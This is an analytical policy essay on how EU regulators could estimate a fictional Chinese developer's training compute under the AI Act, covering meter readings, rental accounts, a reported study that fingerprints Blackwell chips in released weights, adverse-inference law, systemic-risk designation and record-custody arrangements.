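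China also objects to tracking. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. China has an obvious interest in keeping American officials from mapping its computing power, but friendlier governments might object too. Malaysia, for example, could reasonably ask who would see the map of its data centers and what else they would use it for.

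In the fictional case, the 2,000 rented chips would pass every location check, because they were in Malaysia all along and nobody had smuggled them. The monitoring data from such a tool could be more useful. In December 2025, Nvidia said that operators could also use its optional fleet software to track power use and utilization. If the American operator had installed the software and kept the readings, they would cover the 60 days of the training run, and the Commission should ask for them along with the bills.

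## Reaching a finding when the records do not come

An investigator can send every request described so far and still have incomplete records, such as an operator's bill without the scheduler logs, or a chip count without the bill. The Commission has to classify the model without waiting for China or Malaysia to reply. To do so, it has to estimate the training compute from the available evidence, judge how sure it is of the estimate, and find a legal basis for acting on it.

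### Estimating a run from the outside

An investigator who has the weights still needs the number of training tokens for the model formula, and can estimate it from similar models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion. At 15 trillion tokens, the fictional model's 150 billion parameters would give about 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP. The more careful version of the developer declared 9.2 trillion tokens, which would look low but possible, because a company may prefer a smaller set of better text.

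Benchmark scores are a weaker guide to training compute, because a developer can train its model on a stronger model's answers (distillation) and get high scores with relatively little compute.

Electricity use is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the developer's word. Ansari notes that investigators can convert it into an approximate number of operations, and that infrared images can reveal an undeclared data center by its heat. The 2,000 rented chips would draw about 3 megawatts with cooling and use 4.32 million kilowatt-hours over 60 days. At 40% utilization, that supports 4.1 × 10^24 operations, or about 9.6 × 10^17 per kilowatt-hour. But the meter reading doesn't show utilization, because a chip can draw nearly as much power when it works inefficiently. For the same reading, utilization between 30% and 50% would give a total between about 3.1 × 10^24 and 5.2 × 10^24 operations.

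Satellite pictures suit much larger sites. Analysts can count the cooling units at a campus that draws hundreds of megawatts. Three megawatts of equipment would fit in one hall of a shared building, and a picture of the roof wouldn't show which tenant was using the power.

Closer measurements might at least show whether a machine was training a model. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used 930 recordings of physical signals from chips that were training models, running finished ones or doing unrelated work, plus 170 recordings of training that the researchers had tried to disguise. The software updates the model's parameters at the end of each training step, which leaves a recognizable pattern in the signal. Its detector includes a rule that relabels a recording as training if the signal dips deeply enough. The researchers set the limit so that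 the rule never misfired on their ordinary recordings of other work, so the lack of false alarms there doesn't predict how often it would misfire elsewhere. An idle chip can also cause a dip. The method would be more useful for future runs than for the fictional one, since hourly meter readings are far too coarse for it.

Company accounts may show the rent. In Singapore, a company with a corporate shareholder generally has to file accounts, so the subsidiary's should be available. Suppose they show $5.76 million spent on computing services. If prices at the time ranged from $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the subsidiary bought between 1.9 million and 3.8 million chip-hours. At 40% utilization, even the lower figure gives about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well above the 1.7 × 10^24 that the investigator needs. The accounts may not be available if a friendly businessman owns the company, because Singapore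 generally exempts solvent companies with a few individual shareholders from filing them.

Trade data is less directly connected to any particular training run. Customs records can show how many servers an importer received, but not who rented them. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At the fictional cluster's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, that would be about a million chips. If the estimate is right, a Chinese developer could easily have more chips at home than it declares, but the national total can't show that this developer does.

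### Hardware traces in released models

In November 2026, news organizations reported that researchers had found traces of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in leading Chinese models. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published the original study, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, on 12 November. It used only weights that the models' developers had released.

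The method relies on how software sets a model's weights before training. It fills them with numbers that look random but follow entirely from a starting number called a seed. The chip splits this job among many parallel threads, which take turns filling the weights, each from its own sequence of numbers. The second number in the first thread's sequence goes in position five if there are four threads, but in position six if there are five. The arrangement therefore depends on the number of threads, which depends on the chip.

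A large enough job uses 2,048 threads per processor core, according to *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026). That comes to 270,336 threads on the older Hopper chips, which have 132 cores. Among Blackwell chips, it comes to 303,104 threads on the B200 and B300, which have 148 cores, and 311,296 on the GB200 and GB300, which have 152.

Training changes most of the weights, but those reserved for words that never appear in the training data barely change. The others keep a faint relationship to their starting values. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) makes this plausible. It reports that models trained on about 10 billion tokens could still be matched to their own starting weights, with p-values below 0.01. However, that experiment traced models to their starting weights, not to their hardware, and the fictional developer's run was more than a thousand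 times longer.

Unemployment Labs searched roughly 6 trillion combinations of seed and thread layout for the ones that best reproduced the surviving patterns. It then tested each match on weights it had left out of the search. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, it also confirmed the match on physical Blackwell chips. Six models matched:

| Model | Developer | Matching chips | Estimated number of chips |
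|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | B200 or B300 | 250–4,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | GB200 or GB300 | 750–6,000 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | GB200 or GB300 | 1,000–8,000 |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | GB200 or GB300 | No separate estimate |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | B200 or B300 | 200–2,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | GB200 or GB300 | 400–6,500 |

Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be the same model with further training, so the table may describe only five separate runs. Earlier models from these four companies matched Hopper. So did the newest Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun models that Unemployment Labs could read.

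The matches are almost certainly not coincidences. Sigma measures how far a result stands above random variation, and in a search of this size the best match produced by chance should reach about 8 sigma. The strongest evidence for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. A high sigma doesn't rule out a systematic mistake, however. The only evidence on that comes from a test with known answers, in which the method was right for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. That result is impressive, but the sample is small. A method that failed 10% of the time would still get all 24 right about 8% of the time.

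The other possible explanation is AMD's MI300X chip, which an engineer can configure to produce the same layouts. According to Owen, the researchers tested this on DeepSeek-V4-Flash using 377 values that Nvidia and AMD chips would calculate differently. The model's values matched Nvidia's in 363 cases and AMD's in none. The test was inconclusive for the other five models. Unemployment Labs considers AMD very unlikely for those, because the developer would have had to configure a whole cluster in an unusual way.

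The traces show what kind of chip created the starting weights. They don't prove that the same kind did the training, and they don't show where the chips were or who owned them. Unemployment Labs calculated the chip counts in the table with the model formula, not from the traces, assuming 35% utilization and, for most of the models, two to three months of training. An investigator can't use these counts to check a compute claim, because a developer that understated its training tokens would also lower the estimated number of chips.

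This evidence is most useful when it contradicts the developer's file. If the fictional developer had declared only Chinese-made chips but its weights matched Hopper chips, the Commission would have a very good reason to ask questions. In the example itself, both clusters use the same kind of chip, so the trace would look the same whether or not the developer used the Malaysian one. Developers also now know about the test and can avoid it by creating the starting weights on an ordinary processor.

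### The fictional total as a range

Suppose the Commission can establish only that the Singapore subsidiary rented between 1,000 and 3,000 chips in Malaysia for the 60 days. It assumes that utilization was the same at both sites, somewhere between 30% and 50%, and that every chip worked on the declared model. The totals for the home and rented chips together are:

| Rented chips | At 30% | At 40% | At 50% | Utilization needed | Over 10^25 FLOP? |
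|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 1.04 × 10^25 | 1.30 × 10^25 | 38.6% | Possibly |
| 2,000 | 9.3 × 10^24 | 1.24 × 10^25 | 1.56 × 10^25 | 32.2% | Probably |
| 3,000 | 1.09 × 10^25 | 1.45 × 10^25 | 1.81 × 10^25 | 27.6% | Certainly |

If every utilization in the range were equally likely, the chances would be about 57%, 89% and 100%. That assumption is a guess, so the percentages only roughly indicate what the words in the last column mean.

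The Commission can get a firmer answer by holding the developer to its own declaration of 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP at home. The developer had no reason to exaggerate a figure that brought it closer to the threshold. If that figure is right, 1,000 rented chips would push the total over the threshold at about 33% utilization, so the model probably passed it. With 2,000 or 3,000 chips it certainly did, because the utilization needed falls to about 16% or 11%.

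"Certainly" here still holds only if the chips worked on the declared model. If only a third of the work on 3,000 chips went into that model's training run, the result is the same as for 1,000 chips.

### What the law lets an authority infer

An adverse inference is a conclusion that a decision-maker draws against a party because that party withheld evidence. Trade law has a related rule, called "facts available", which lets an authority decide a case on whatever other evidence it has if a company doesn't provide necessary information in time. Under the World Trade Organization's anti-dumping rules, authorities should treat secondary sources with "special circumspection" and check them against independent ones where practicable. Under the same rules, a company may get a worse result if it doesn't cooperate.

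The difference can be large. In 2024 the EU imposed extra duties on electric cars from China to offset subsidies. BYD, which cooperated, got a rate of 17%. SAIC got 35.3%, the same as companies that hadn't cooperated at all, because the European Commission decided that SAIC's answers were incomplete. SAIC complained that the Commission had asked for trade secrets, including battery formulas. An AI developer could make a similar complaint about a request for training logs.

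The EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation, the law in the Nuctech case, also lets the Commission rely on the facts available when a company withholds information or obstructs an inspection. The law firm Sorainen (2026) reports the Commission's preliminary view that the online marketplace Temu failed to comply with several requests during an inspection in Ireland in December 2025. The requests concerned the management of Temu's EU business, its computer systems and certain business records.

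The AI Act has no facts-available clause, so before fining a developer for a hidden cluster, the Commission has to prove that the cluster contributed to the model. EU competition cases suggest how it could do so with incomplete records. In *Aalborg Portland*, a 2004 judgment about a cement cartel, the Court of Justice accepted that an authority with only fragments of evidence may infer the rest if no other explanation is plausible. It also held that some evidence requires an explanation from the company, and that the authority may treat the point as proved if the company gives none.

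A bill for 2.88 million chip-hours would call for such an explanation, but a rumor about a Malaysian cluster would not. If the developer replied that the chips ran failed experiments and then refused to provide any logs, the Commission could reasonably conclude that they were used for the main run. It should ask questions of fact, because the court held in *Orkem* in 1989 that the Commission may not force a company to admit a violation. It can safely ask how many chips the subsidiary rented, but probably not whether the developer hid them to stay under the threshold.

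The developer's own calculation of its training compute is also worth requesting. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that providers must keep records of how they estimated this figure. A developer that has already sent the Commission a total would struggle to explain why it can't send the calculation behind it.

American judges can go further when a company disobeys an order to produce evidence. In 1982 the Supreme Court approved a trial judge's decision to treat jurisdiction over several foreign insurers as established because they had withheld records relevant to that question.

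### Designation on other grounds

The Commission can put the model in the systemic-risk class without proving how many operations were used to train it. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it may designate a model that presents systemic risks even if the provider never notified the Commission. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the AI Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment of the criteria, so the Commission can combine several pieces of moderately good evidence.

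The criteria are in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII* shows that estimated cost, training time or energy use may stand in for a count of operations. The later criteria, on the Future of Life Institute's website, include a presumption of high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. In the fictional case, the Commission could use this evidence:

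| Criterion | Evidence that needs no training logs |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 150 billion active, counted in the weights |
| Size or quality of the training data | The number of tokens that the developer declared |
| Compute, or cost, time and energy | Rent in the subsidiary's accounts; meter readings |
| Types of input and output | Tests of the released model |
| Benchmarks, autonomy and use of tools | Public scores; an Article 92 evaluation |
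| Effect on the EU market | Number of registered business users |
| Registered end-users | The developer's customer figures |

This is probably the Commission's best route. The Commission can designate the model without first settling a dispute about utilization in Malaysia, and the designation requires the developer to assess and reduce the model's risks, which was the purpose of the threshold. But the Commission would still have to prove that the developer lied or missed a notification deadline before fining it for either.

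A developer that withholds its logs during this procedure risks being unable to rely on them later. It can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for detailed new reasons that "have arisen since the designation decision", and logs that existed all along would be a doubtful basis. The developer could challenge the designation in court, but a judge normally assesses a decision on the facts the Commission had at the time. A developer whose logs would clear it should therefore produce them before the Commission decides.

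### Restricting the model under Article 93

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request measures from a developer "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission can tell the developer to comply with its basic duties, including the duty to keep technical documentation, so it could require a corrected file that lists the missing compute. It can require the developer to reduce a risk if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the article calls these measures requests, the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply.

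Missing logs alone would be a weak reason to take a model off the market. The text doesn't require an evaluation before a withdrawal, but EU measures have to be proportionate, and the Commission could designate the model and require safety tests instead. The case for restricting the model is much stronger if the developer also blocks those tests, because then nobody outside the company knows what the model can do.

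Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* notes that providers also have the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on product checks. Under these rights, an authority must normally state the exact reasons for its action and give the provider at least ten working days to respond before it acts.

The case can also end in a settlement. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer, and the Commission can then make the developer's promises binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to competition law, where a company can end an investigation by changing its behavior, without a formal finding against it. A settlement is available only for a model with systemic risk, and the promises must reduce such a risk. The fictional developer would therefore have to accept that its model is classified as having systemic risk before it could offer to monitor its foreign clusters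 as part of a settlement.

### Punishing a company for obeying its own law

Suppose China refuses the developer permission to export its logs under the Data Security Law. The developer has no control over that law, so if the Commission counts the missing logs against the developer, it is penalizing the company for a dispute between governments.

The inference may also be wrong. A refusal is evidence of guilt only if guilty developers refuse more often than honest ones. Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer is hiding compute. If no law forbids disclosure, perhaps 90% of guilty developers and 10% of honest ones would refuse, so a refusal would raise the chance to 90%. If a law really does forbid it, all guilty developers might refuse, but so might 90% of honest ones, and a refusal would raise the chance only to about 53%.

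The Commission can reply that it is setting conditions for a product, as with car emissions, and that nobody forced the developer to sell in Europe. This is a good defense of the classification, but it doesn't justify a fine well, because fining the company would blame it for something it may have been unable to do.

Excusing missing records because of a foreign ban would also treat developers unequally. Any government could exempt its companies from the compute threshold by passing such a ban, and developers in countries without one would have to meet safety duties that their competitors avoided.

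An export ban seldom covers all of a company's records. Refusing to provide the subsidiary's logs from Singapore, which the ban does not cover, is much better evidence of concealment than refusing to export the logs held in the home country.

The US Supreme Court's 1958 decision about Swiss bank records offers a sensible middle course. The court held that a judge should not have dismissed a company's claim over missing records when the company had tried in good faith to get them released, but it left the judge free to draw unfavorable inferences about particular events. The Commission could likewise choose not to fine a developer for withholding records that a ban really covered, provided the developer had asked for permission early and offered substitutes. It could still classify the model on the remaining evidence. A mistaken classification would require the developer to do some testing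 and reporting, but if the Commission ignored every record that a foreign government chose to block, it could not enforce the threshold.

### Terms to set before training starts

The best time to secure evidence is before the first chip starts running. The AI Act doesn't require any of the terms below, so the Commission would need a new law or something to offer in return. Christoph notes that under the Commission's guidelines, companies that sign its code of practice can expect more trust, and those that don't can expect more information requests. The Commission could likewise ask fewer questions of developers that agree to preserve their compute records in Europe.

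Under such an agreement, the developer and its operators could send scheduler logs and chip-hour totals to a custodian in Dublin every week. A Chinese blocking order could stop later deliveries but couldn't remove the files already in Ireland. These copies would survive an order better than any other evidence, provided that the custodian held the decryption key and had standing instructions to release the files to the Commission. If the custodian needed the developer's permission each time, the order could forbid the developer to give it.

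Getting the home logs to Dublin would be the hard part. Chinese officials would see that the custodian served a foreign authority, and might refuse approval under Article 36. The developer could then ask to deposit only a cryptographic hash of each week's log, so that the log could be checked if it ever became available. Logs from Malaysia would be easier to send, but a developer that planned to hide the cluster wouldn't send them, so the operator's own deliveries matter more.

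The operator would need permission to make those deliveries. In the rental contract, the tenant could irrevocably consent to the operator sending usage records to named regulators, and the parties could choose Singapore law. A Chinese order probably wouldn't cancel that consent in a Singapore court. The operator might still refuse to send the records for fear of Chinese retaliation, especially if it depended on Chinese customers. Automatic monthly reports would help, since many records would reach the regulator before any order was issued. American officials could make such a clause standard by requiring it in the licenses that operators now need to serve Chinese-owned tenants.

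Independent assessors inside the company could find what the other two arrangements miss. Someone who attends planning meetings and can read the engineers' messages has a good chance of hearing about 2,000 chips in Malaysia. The Commission is interested in the general idea. Its *Call for participants* sought expert advice on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk, and its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence. Both documents are about evaluating models, but a compute assessor would also need to understand cluster logs and rental accounts.

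An assessor in China would be the least likely of the three to keep working after a blocking order. The company could cancel the assessor's access the same day, and anyone who continued reporting to Brussels could face punishment under Chinese law. The Commission could still use reports it had already received. It would do better to place the assessor in the Singapore office, which signs the rental contracts and pays the bills.
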